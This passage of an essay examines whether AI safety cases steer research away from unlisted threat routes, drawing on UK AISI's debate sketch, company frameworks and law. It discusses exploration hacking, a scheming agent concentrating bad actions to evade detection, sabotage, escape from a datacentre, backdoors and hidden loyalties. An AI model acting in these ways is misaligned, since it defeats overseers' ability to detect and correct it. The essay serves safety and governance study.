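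Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's safety framework partly informed its five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. One of those criteria requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is a hard standard for a slow loss of human influence to meet. OpenAI (2026) has since carried relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework into the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document. A choice made at one company can spread to a competitor and then into legal compliance, where it may be harder to change.

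Quantitative risk models have a similar problem. According to Jackson and colleagues, the choice of which pathways and variables to represent is difficult to revisit later. Part of the reason may be that each added parameter creates more possible correlations to consider than the one before. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most modellers avoid this work by assuming that the parameters are independent, but Jackson and colleagues think that assumption is rarely justified.

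Feakins and colleagues object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of hardening safety arguments into firm standards, because in traditional safety engineering a safety case is supposed to stay flexible and specific to its context. Feakins and colleagues also describe a case of uncritical copying. The International AI Safety Report cited Clymer and colleagues' brief recommendation that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, although Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases. This example concerns a review method, but an incomplete list of threat routes could spread in the same way.

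The best evidence against hardening is that companies do revise their formats. OpenAI reorganised its categories in 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Constantin reports that the rewrite was prompted by the Hugging Face breach and by a finding that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. But the breach was a conspicuous incident, and the finding was in a category that OpenAI already tracked. A route that has no threshold and causes harm gradually may never prompt a revision in either way.

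### Signs of hardening

An unchanged list does not establish hardening, because the list may still be right. Stronger evidence would be a route that gains a credible threat model and usable tests but stays off later editions of the list, with no new argument that it is minor. Another sign would be several companies omitting the same route while their own researchers describe it as serious. DeepMind's treatment of mistakes comes close, but DeepMind is only one company, and the omission may have been a reasonable way to divide the work.

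An experiment could test whether lists of threat routes narrow people's thinking. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out their own threat routes before they read the developer's, so that the developer's analysis doesn't bias them. Researchers could give the developer's list to half of the reviewers at the start and withhold it from the rest. If the reviewers who saw the list proposed fewer routes from outside it, the list would be limiting what they looked for. This seems feasible, since Barrett and colleagues completed their entire review with six people and about four person-months of work.

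Linking hardening to displacement would also require evidence that staff or money moved towards the listed routes after other organisations adopted the list, and by more than earlier trends would predict. So far there is good evidence that people reuse formats, but much less evidence that reuse keeps a well-studied route off the list.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could provide evidence on this. In 2025 the company declined to track self-replication, saying the threat model was immature. If researchers have since developed that threat model and good tests for it, and the new framework still leaves self-replication untracked without giving a new reason, then OpenAI will have kept the exclusion after its original reason stopped applying.

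## The argument that writing a safety case exposes neglected routes

Writing a safety case could also have the opposite effect to displacement, by drawing attention to neglected problems. When a developer sets out an argument claim by claim, anyone can see which claims lack support, and researchers and funders can then address them. On this view, the field would neglect more problems without safety cases.

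UK AISI's alignment team makes this argument most clearly. It starts from the problem that research groups need to coordinate, because the most useful research for one group depends on what the others are doing. For example, a theoretical result about a training method is of little use until somebody finds an efficient way to run the method. These dependencies are hard to see, and the team blames this for the drift towards appealing or tractable problems mentioned in the previous section. Its remedy is the safety case sketch, an outline of the argument a developer might one day make, with gaps left where the evidence is missing.

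### From an alignment proposal to a list of problems

The team takes a proposal for aligning AI systems and breaks it into the claims that would have to be true for a system to be safe. It marks the claims that lack good support and restates the gaps as problems in existing fields, such as complexity theory or game theory. It then looks for specialists in those fields who don't yet work on alignment, and funds them. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau says the team wants to pay for as many attempts at each problem as possible, because many of the approaches are "somewhat neglected".

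The team's worked example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It imagines a company that has trained an AI research agent by having two systems debate each answer and rewarding the one that the judge picks. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. To show that the agent is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

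1. Training has taught the two debaters to play about as well as they can, so that neither would gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small in use, because the company goes on training the agent on its real work.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

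Exploration hacking could undermine the first claim. A debater might avoid certain winning arguments during training, perhaps to hide them from humans, and training can't reinforce what the debater never tries. Its scores would level off and training would look finished. The team does not know how to rule this out and calls it a major gap. The team also assumes that exploration hacking is the main danger to this claim, which it calls "mostly a hunch", and the box in the diagram for evidence of this is blank.

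The second claim also has a blank box. Under older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could force a draw with a false argument whose flaw neither side could find in a reasonable time. The team hopes to avoid this with a newer form, in which one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. But this works only if small changes in the estimates leave the final answer the same, and the team isn't yet sure how to show this. Human judges are another difficulty, because their shared biases won't cancel out over a long training run the way their random mistakes should.

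Restating a gap can let different researchers work on separate parts of it. The team turns part of the exploration hacking problem into a search for "bad contexts", inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly. Researchers who study the inside of models can search for these inputs without deciphering an entire network, and debate theorists can do their own part on the assumption that the search will succeed. The team thinks the existing problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as the field now has.

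The team says these problems were known before the sketch, so it is hard to credit the method with discovering them. But it did change the priorities of at least one team member, who writes in the comments below the agenda that the exercise made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the whole problem than before. There is also funding for the method, as the Alignment Project, a fund backed by UK AISI and others, awarded over £27 million in its first round.

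The restating step has its own bias, because a gap that no existing field recognises is hard to hand to a specialist. Another commenter on the agenda argues that some notions, possibly including systematic human error, are too large for researchers to formalise first and apply afterwards. The method may therefore bring back some of the drift towards tractable problems that it is meant to correct. The team tries to limit this. *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI's guide for grant applicants, explains that some fields have more detailed entries mostly because the team and its collaborators have worked on them, and it invites proposals on unlisted problems. Still, applicants will probably find it easier to write proposals for problems that the funder has already described in detail.

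### Gaps inside an argument and outside it

A better example is the rare fault, described earlier, that spreads from one copy of a model to the others. Joshua Clymer noticed this fault, which few people were studying, while considering how to write a comprehensive safety case.

A comprehensive case would force developers to consider the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the fault appears once in ten million conversations. A developer who tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100 million conversations with users would produce it about ten times. The developer could simply report a clean test result, but to argue that the model is safe in use, they would have to explain why that result is enough. Clymer concluded that developers would probably need a varied population of models that don't share the same faults. Few people were thinking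 about this, and Clymer says he wouldn't have been either without the safety case.

This is one researcher's account of his own thinking, and somebody else might have found the problem another way. It is still the most direct evidence for the view, because it concerns a threat route, not just a gap in a chosen method. But noticing a route doesn't guarantee that it gets listed. Anthropic's February 2026 report discusses this kind of spread without giving it a pathway.

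An argument has a gap inside it when its top claim depends on another claim that nobody has adequately supported. A threat route is outside the argument if it could lead to catastrophe even when every claim in the argument is true. Clymer's case was "comprehensive" and covered everything the copies might do in use, so the spreading fault was inside it. Most sketches have a much narrower top claim.

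The debate sketch has gaps of both kinds. Under its fourth claim, the sketch lists three ways the agent could do serious harm: sabotaging research by producing false papers, smuggling out malicious code, and escaping from the datacentre. For simplicity, it argues only against sabotage. Readers can see that the arguments about code and escape are missing, and a researcher could write them. A side-claim is that the list covers all the relevant failure modes, and the company would support this with threat modelling and expert advice. The side-claim is reasonable for one sealed datacentre, because the agent can affect the outside world only through what it sends out or by escaping.

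But even if the company fills every blank box and all four claims are true, people could gradually lose their influence over AI development. Because the agent is honest and its papers are good, the company could rely on it for more and more decisions, and its competitors could do the same with theirs. This could happen without any agent writing a false paper, inserting malicious code or escaping. The sketch comes closest to addressing this when it notes that a separate argument, about the AI assistant that advises staff, should cover the decline of human performance through overreliance. The sketch also largely leaves out hidden loyalties. Its argument assumes that the company wants training to reward correct answers, so it offers little protection against staff who secretly train the agent to favour someone.

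The arithmetic behind the fourth claim shows that a company can learn little from a sound argument about routes the argument leaves out. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and faking a paper takes at least ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. (A scheming agent could raise the chance to one in ten by taking ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine.) But if an unlisted route needs only one bad action, 63% of runs would contain at least one, given the same rate and independence. The company would not learn this from the sketch, because the figure of ten came from an analysis of sabotage.

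Work on gaps inside a safety case can still help with routes outside it. Pfau suggests treating exploration hacking and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) as the same problem of finding bad contexts. Solving it may also let researchers find some deliberately planted loyalties. This help is likely to be uneven, since a tool for searching one model doesn't address how several companies' models behave together.

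Writing a safety case can also fail to expose gaps inside its argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten hypothetical papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they can fail together, even though every claim in the safety case has evidence. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the debate sketch, so this warning comes from people who favour the method. The argument that writing a safety case exposes neglected routes depends on people being good at judging whether a body of research is broad enough, which the paper lists among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed.

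### Searching beyond the argument

Safety engineers in older industries look for hazards before they write the argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety management always begins by describing the system and its setting and identifying what could cause harm. Engineers then keep a log of each hazard, which can be linked to the actions meant to reduce it. The safety case draws on this work, so its list of threat routes comes from a search that didn't depend on the chosen argument.

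*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several ways to search for hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team breaks the system into parts and works out how each could fail and what would follow. Other methods start from a harmful event and work backwards to its causes.

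A team that applied the guideword "more" to the number of agents in the debate sketch would ask what happens when the company runs 500 sealed datacentres, or when five competitors each run their own. Applying "less" to human review would lead the team to consider whether staff might stop reading the papers closely. Those questions lead towards the risks of collusion and gradual loss of human influence, but the team could check the four claims without asking them.

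Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that the methods are harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Published catalogues of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but they can also give a false sense that the list is complete. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide what counts as a hazard, and whether a badly specified goal is one in itself or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

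Independent critics can also search for neglected routes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare developers to defence lawyers, who argue for one side and need an opponent. They propose that the safety-case team attack its own argument first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. In one case they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and someone involved credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The paper's checklist for developers includes the example of adding a threat "that nobody is talking about in the literature".

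AI companies have made few public commitments to search like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether their safety frameworks include a process for finding new kinds of risk, and gave every company between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicate that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, but neither describes a search designed to find them. The scores cover written policies and may understate what companies do. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

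Independent scrutiny has done more to expose neglected routes. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, discussed in the previous section, noted several routes that the company's framework omits. UK AISI has also widened its work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, recalls that safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at first, and that broader topics later took up 80%. During that shift, the institute split its Safety Case Team into several teams.

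A company could also account for unlisted routes by stating how confident it is that its list is complete. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. Treating the parts as independent, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. If one part is the claim that the list of routes is complete, and the company is only 80% sure of that, confidence in the whole falls to 77% when the other six stay at 99.3%. Even perfect evidence on those six would raise it only to 80%. Looking for unlisted routes would then raise overall confidence more than further work on the listed ones. But the company's figure would be hard to defend, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a list of AI threat routes is complete, and a company under pressure to release a model could choose a high one.

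Even an obvious gap may not attract research. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says in its framework that it leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously and copying themselves because the existing studies are immature and often lack clear threat models or developed methods of testing. Under UK AISI's method, those shortcomings would instead be research problems to fund.

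## The argument that safety cases carry too little weight to matter

Safety cases can reduce research on a route, or draw attention to it, only if they lead somebody to change what they study. Sceptics doubt that this happens much. If a company will release its model whatever the safety case contains, evidence about a listed route benefits the company little more than evidence about an unlisted one. In the one-lab model, λ (the weight the lab puts on credit) is then close to zero, and the format hardly affects research.

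### What the sceptics doubt

The main sceptics are Joshua Clymer, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. All three have worked there, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be, and they also doubt different things.

Companies and governments may not adopt safety cases. Clymer thinks a company could write a comprehensive case today, but that publishing it would be more work than it is worth. He points to the nuclear industry, where safety cases run to hundreds of pages and take a long time to review. He thinks Americans have good reason not to want that friction, and in the United States he would use the term "risk assessments" instead. According to Greenblatt, a strong case would require security against the best-resourced attackers and a way to deal with scheming, and he thinks companies are unlikely to have either within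 four years. He also thinks a government is somewhat unlikely to come to share his view of the danger in time to demand such a case.

Clymer is more hopeful about some risks, and thinks companies can already give high assurance against people using their models to make chemical or biological weapons. He doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, though he thinks a couple of years of careful research could justify more than 90% confidence.

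Safety cases may also do little to change what companies do. Greenblatt expects them to have some effect, but a relatively small one, especially at less responsible companies, and doesn't expect a company to slow down on its own if it fails to make a strong case. This doubt bears most directly on omission, because a company can publish a safety case every year and still give its researchers no reason to care which threat routes it includes.

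This argument is weaker against the view that writing a safety case exposes neglected routes. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, which doesn't depend on a company acting on the safety case. No company had to act on his argument for him to notice the rare fault that spreads between copies of a model. Getting other people to study such a fault is harder and requires someone with money to take the argument seriously.

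The sceptics also doubt that safety cases are a good use of researchers' time. Clymer would rather people did ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company. Shlegeris thinks safety researchers concentrate far too much on futures with enough political will for expensive and inconvenient precautions, and that safety cases get more attention than their likelihood justifies. Greenblatt worries about tests that could support a safety case if the model passed, but would change nobody's actions if it failed. But an anonymous expert who answered the same questions as Clymer thought safety cases should probably be a large focus, because a developer that wants to release a potentially unsafe system should have to argue for doing so.

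Greenblatt's worry about tests is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety case formats don't direct research. If people are building tests because a safety case might need them, the format already influences what they work on, even if it doesn't influence the company. Researchers can get credit for such work from funders or from each other. UK AISI, for instance, funds work on gaps in its safety case sketches, though no company has to fill those gaps. Safety cases could therefore affect some research even if they carry too little weight to make AI safer.

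### Anthropic's lapsed promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to something close to a safety case. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy also required that if Anthropic's tests couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

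Anthropic was never required to make the affirmative case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, and it still published a sabotage risk report on the model. Two weeks later, it dropped the requirement in version 3.0 of the policy.

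Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the idea of a "strong argument" for safety, but mainly as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for misalignment but doesn't guarantee it. It promises a risk report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from model releases, and an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

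Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. A report must have outside review if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also demand a review of any report, though that review may be private. Reviewers can publish their disagreements in a public review, but they cannot stop a release.

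Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a model past that threshold, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation is likely in a close race that includes a careless competitor.

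The policy puts little pressure on Anthropic to address unlisted threat routes. Each report must cover the threats listed in the policy, and Anthropic decides whether to add others. The August 2026 edition includes a claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which a critic could challenge by identifying a serious route it had missed. That might embarrass the company, but the critic could not force it to revise the report.

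### Why a weak promise can still steer research

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the change in policy at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity about his work there, he says the old policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He says this pressure was largely why researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something very much like the old policy.

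He says the pressure came mostly from leadership having publicly backed a goal, rather than from fear of a forced pause. Everyone at the company knew about the commitment, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews still provide a strong incentive. If so, λ can be well above zero even when no regulator reads the document and no release depends on it.

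Karnofsky also describes something close to displacement. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights and limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that the company may have underinvested as a result in the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of threats. He does not measure this loss, and his concern is about security measures rather than the routes in a safety case. Still, it is an insider's account of a named goal possibly taking effort from unnamed ones, an effect that proponents of the displacement argument have otherwise had to infer from incentives.

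The pressure worked only when the goal was achievable. Protecting against jailbreaks was ambitious but possible. The security that the old policy seemed to require for later models was out of reach without a long pause, and Karnofsky says it left staff choosing between long shots and ordinary incremental work. So adding a very hard threat route to a list may do little to increase research on it. Gradual loss of human influence could be listed and still be neglected, because no company has an achievable target for it.

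Karnofsky's account covers one company, and he helped design both its old policy and its new one. It also concerns a policy with named safeguards, whereas a risk report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He considers this an advantage of risk reports, because staff can be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't trigger an unreasonable penalty. Under version 3, he expects the pressure to come from a separate roadmap of public safety goals. People could therefore work on a route that is missing from the risk report because it is on the roadmap, or neglect one that is in the report because it is not on the roadmap.

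Events in November 2026 gave the reports somewhat more weight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen a private version of the report. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It isn't clear that this announcement triggers the duty to get an outside review, because unless the Trust asks for one, that duty depends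 on the models a report covers.

At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, puts the delay at six weeks, with a possible extension in January, and gives the purpose as stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. This counts against the prediction that companies won't slow down on their own, though six weeks is short. It is weaker evidence that safety cases matter. Cyber risk was outside the core threats in the August report, so a concern can apparently delay a release without a place of its own on the list. (If the worry was that models would hack on their own initiative, it overlaps with misalignment, which is on the list.)

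### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind still uses the term "safety case", which Anthropic avoids. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. It also reviews one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. DeepMind's own managers decide whether the case is good enough. The requirement applies only to capabilities that have a critical level, so a threat route without one never triggers a review.

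OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't require a safety case by name. When a model reaches the "high" level in a tracked category, staff write a report on its safeguards, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so these terms may change.

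At all three companies, somebody can reject a safety argument, but that person works for the company that wants to release the model. This is enough for researchers to get credit if their managers take the process seriously, but it does much less to protect research on a route that the managers have already decided to leave out.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest law in force. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that follows the Code of Practice sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The company doesn't need approval before releasing a model. But under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of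 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reject a safety argument, though the model may already be on the market by then.

In Europe, a developer may also have to address an unlisted route. Besides the Code's four named risks, companies have to consider other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Gradual loss of human influence could qualify as a risk to society. It fits less well under the named risk of loss of control, which concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, because people might still be able to do all three with every model involved. Spending on the named risks is still safer for a company, because it must assess those in every case but makes the first judgement itself on whether any other risk is serious enough to include.

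California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers that break these rules or make false statements about catastrophic risk, but no official can block a model because its safety argument is unconvincing.

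SB 53 also limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A slow loss of human influence falls outside this definition because it involves no single incident. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so even the legal credit available in California may go to that framework rather than to the risk report.

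Britain doesn't require safety cases for frontier AI, though UK AISI has done much to develop them. In November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including safety evidence before release, independent verification of safety claims, statutory access to models and a power to stop. Filling those four would create most of a binding safety-case regime, but a committee can only recommend changes. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law patchy and confused in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If a threat route left out of a safety case caused harm, the developer's customers might therefore pay more than the developer.

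By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on safety arguments by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability wouldn't depend on whether a safety case lists the threat route, so companies would have a reason to study any route that could lead to a lawsuit. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

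| Law or proposal | Can a regulator reject a safety argument? | Can an unlisted route count against the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, usually after release | Yes, if it is a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can punish false statements and broken promises | Hardly, if it is outside the law's definition |
| Britain | No | Only under general law, after harm |
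| Proposals in Congress | Yes, and before release under the MONITOR Act | Yes under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule; otherwise it depends on what the regulator tests |

### How strong the incentive has been

In 2024 the incentive from safety cases was very weak. Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues and UK AISI were still working out what a safety case for frontier AI should contain, and no law required companies to write one. Company safety policies already steered some research, as Anthropic's jailbreak work suggests, but towards particular safeguards.

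The incentive to research threat routes listed in safety cases grew in 2025, mostly inside a few companies. Anthropic had promised an affirmative case and wrote its pilot report, while DeepMind required safety cases at its critical capability levels. The EU published its Code of Practice, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. Researchers at these companies could get credit for working on a listed route, but those at universities or less careful companies would get little.

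By late 2026 the incentive was moderate for the routes named in European law or in regular company reports. Companies had to expect another report within months, an outside reviewer who might disagree in public and, in Europe, a regulator that could withdraw a model. The sceptics were mostly right about the early years, and they are still right that companies in Europe and the United States can release a frontier model without a government accepting a safety case first. Their view is weakest on informal pressure within companies, which seems to have redirected some research before the law required anything.

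This limits what a null result can establish. Suppose that, without any credit, 200 safety papers a year would divide evenly between listed and unlisted routes. In the one-lab model, a λ of 0.1 would reduce the unlisted routes from 100 papers to about 95. Chance would typically move the count by about seven, so a loss of five would be undetectable. A λ of 1 would reduce the count to about 67, which would be easy to detect. If researchers find no shift in 2024 or 2025, they can rule out a strong effect in those years but not a weak one. They would learn almost nothing about what would happen if a regulator could refuse a release. They would also miss most research prompted by Anthropic's pilot of October 2025, which would appear in 2026 or later.

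The early formats could also matter more once the law becomes stricter. Karnofsky observes that, in the current political climate, regulators find it much easier to require practices companies already follow than new ones. So a list that had almost no effect on research when a company wrote it could become the starting point for a binding one.

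## What observations would separate these views

The four views differ on when research on a route would increase, what would happen to routes left off the list, and what people who write safety cases would report about their own priorities.

| Question | Omission takes research away | Formats follow research | Safety cases expose neglected routes | Safety cases carry too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
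| When does research on a route rise? | After listing | Before listing | After somebody points out the gap, with or without listing | At times unrelated to listing |
| What happens to research on omitted routes? | It falls, or grows less than it otherwise would | It keeps to its earlier trend | It grows once the gap is known | It keeps to its earlier trend |
| What do authors of safety cases report? | They moved people from unlisted routes to listed ones | They gathered work that already existed | They took up problems they had overlooked | They changed little |

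More than one view can be right about the same route, since a list that starts as a record of research can later influence what researchers study.

A fall in an omitted route's share of research does little to separate the views, because the share can fall while the amount of research holds steady or grows, as in the one-lab model. A fall in the amount would be stronger evidence of displacement. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If the staff on some route had fallen from 30 to 20 while the field doubled, the fall would be hard to explain without displacement, unless researchers had solved the problem or decided it was minor.

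Testing whether safety cases expose neglected routes also requires knowing when somebody noticed the gap. In May, for example, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's February report had missed the possibility that AI substantially speeds up AI research before fully automating it. That criticism could prompt research from May onward, whether or not Anthropic added the point to its reports.

### Why timing alone cannot show cause

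An outside event can lead both to more research on a threat route and to its inclusion in safety cases. Suppose an AI agent defrauds a bank in March. Researchers start studying the problem in April, a company adds it to its risk report in June, and the first papers appear in October. The papers appear four months after the company lists the threat, but the fraud caused both. A jump in capability can have the same effect, because it gives researchers something to test and makes the danger harder for a company to ignore. An influential paper can too, because other researchers can build on it and safety-case writers can cite it.

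Researchers may also start work on a route because they expect it to be listed. Bowman said in November 2025 that Anthropic had been working on misalignment safety cases for more than two years, including detailed exercises for hypothetical future models. The format could therefore have influenced research at the company well before the pilot report of October 2025. A rise in research before that date would not show that the format followed the research, because researchers may have been preparing for the format.

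### A before-and-after comparison

Economists deal with common causes by adding a comparison group. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the group that a policy affected and subtracts the change in a similar group that it did not affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on a newly listed route rise from 20 to 50 a year, while papers on a comparable unlisted route rise from 20 to 35:

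- Raw rise on the listed route: 50 − 20 = 30
- Common trend, taken from the unlisted route: 35 − 20 = 15
- Estimated effect of listing: 30 − 15 = 15 papers a year

According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), this subtraction works only if research on both routes would have grown by the same amount without the listing (parallel trends), nobody changed their research in advance (no anticipation), and listing one route had no effect on research into the other (no spillover).

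The first two assumptions are hard to check separately. Suppose that in the period before the listing, papers rose from 10 to 20 on the listed route and from 15 to 20 on the unlisted route, so the listed route was already gaining five more papers per period. If it would have kept that advantage without the listing, five of the 15 papers are due to the old trend and the true effect is 10. But if those five papers came from researchers who expected the listing, the route would have started from 15 papers without it and reached 30, so the true effect is 20.

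*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) gives a general formula in which the true effect equals the estimate, plus the effect of anticipation just before the change, minus the difference in trends after it. Data from before the change cannot show which correction to make, because anticipation and unequal trends look the same in them. An announcement date helps, since people can't respond to a policy before they have some reason to expect it. In AI safety, though, researchers often know their company's plans long before the public does.

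Finding no difference in earlier research trends may be only weak evidence that none existed. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for such differences often have too little data to detect them, and most threat routes have been researched for only a few years.

Chance could also explain the difference. If the yearly counts vary at random, as counts of independent events do, the estimate of 15 has a standard error of about 11 and a 95% interval from about −7 to 37. One newly listed route with these numbers therefore couldn't establish that listing had any effect. Five such pairs of routes with the same average result would narrow the interval to roughly 5 to 25, but few newly listed routes are available to compare so far.

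### A gain for one route and a loss for another

The third assumption, no spillover, is the one that the displacement argument denies. If listing a route draws researchers away from an unlisted one, the unlisted route is no longer an unaffected comparison. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, make this point about markets in general, and safety teams that hire from the same small pool of people are in a similar position. Three different histories would all produce the estimate of 15:

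| What listing did | Both routes without listing | Effect on listed route | Effect on unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought in new researchers | 35 | +15 | 0 |
| Moved researchers between routes | 42.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| Produced work that helped both | 30 | +20 | +5 |

Only the second history involves displacement, although papers on the unlisted route still rise from 20 to 35 in it. To tell the histories apart, researchers need a third group that the listing could not have affected. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how studies of new factories leave neighbouring counties out of the comparison group, because the factory may affect them too, and treat them as a separate group. In AI safety, the equivalent of neighbouring counties would be topics whose researchers could easily switch to the listed route.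 If papers on more distant topics rose from 20 to 40, then compared with that trend the listed route would have gained 10 papers and the unlisted route would have lost five.

The distant topics are hard to choose. For example, research on fairness in lending probably loses few researchers to the study of sabotage by AI models, but it may grow for different reasons.

Studies of the pandemic show how a fall in output can be mistaken for displacement. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, examined 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. Output on the topics most closely related to Covid rose about 6.5-fold, while output on unrelated topics fell by 10 to 12%. That fall is a year-on-year change with no unaffected group for comparison, so it also includes the effects of closed laboratories and everything else that happened in 2020.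 *Collateral damage* found that publication rates fell by similar amounts in medical and non-medical fields. Few people outside medicine can have switched to studying the coronavirus, which suggests that disruption explains much of the fall.

Riccaboni and Verginer's grant data provide better evidence of displacement. The number of papers that cited grants from before 2019 roughly tripled in the topics closest to Covid. Funders had not awarded those grants for Covid research, so at least some money moved. Comparable evidence for AI safety would be a grant for research on an unlisted route that ended up paying for work on a listed one.

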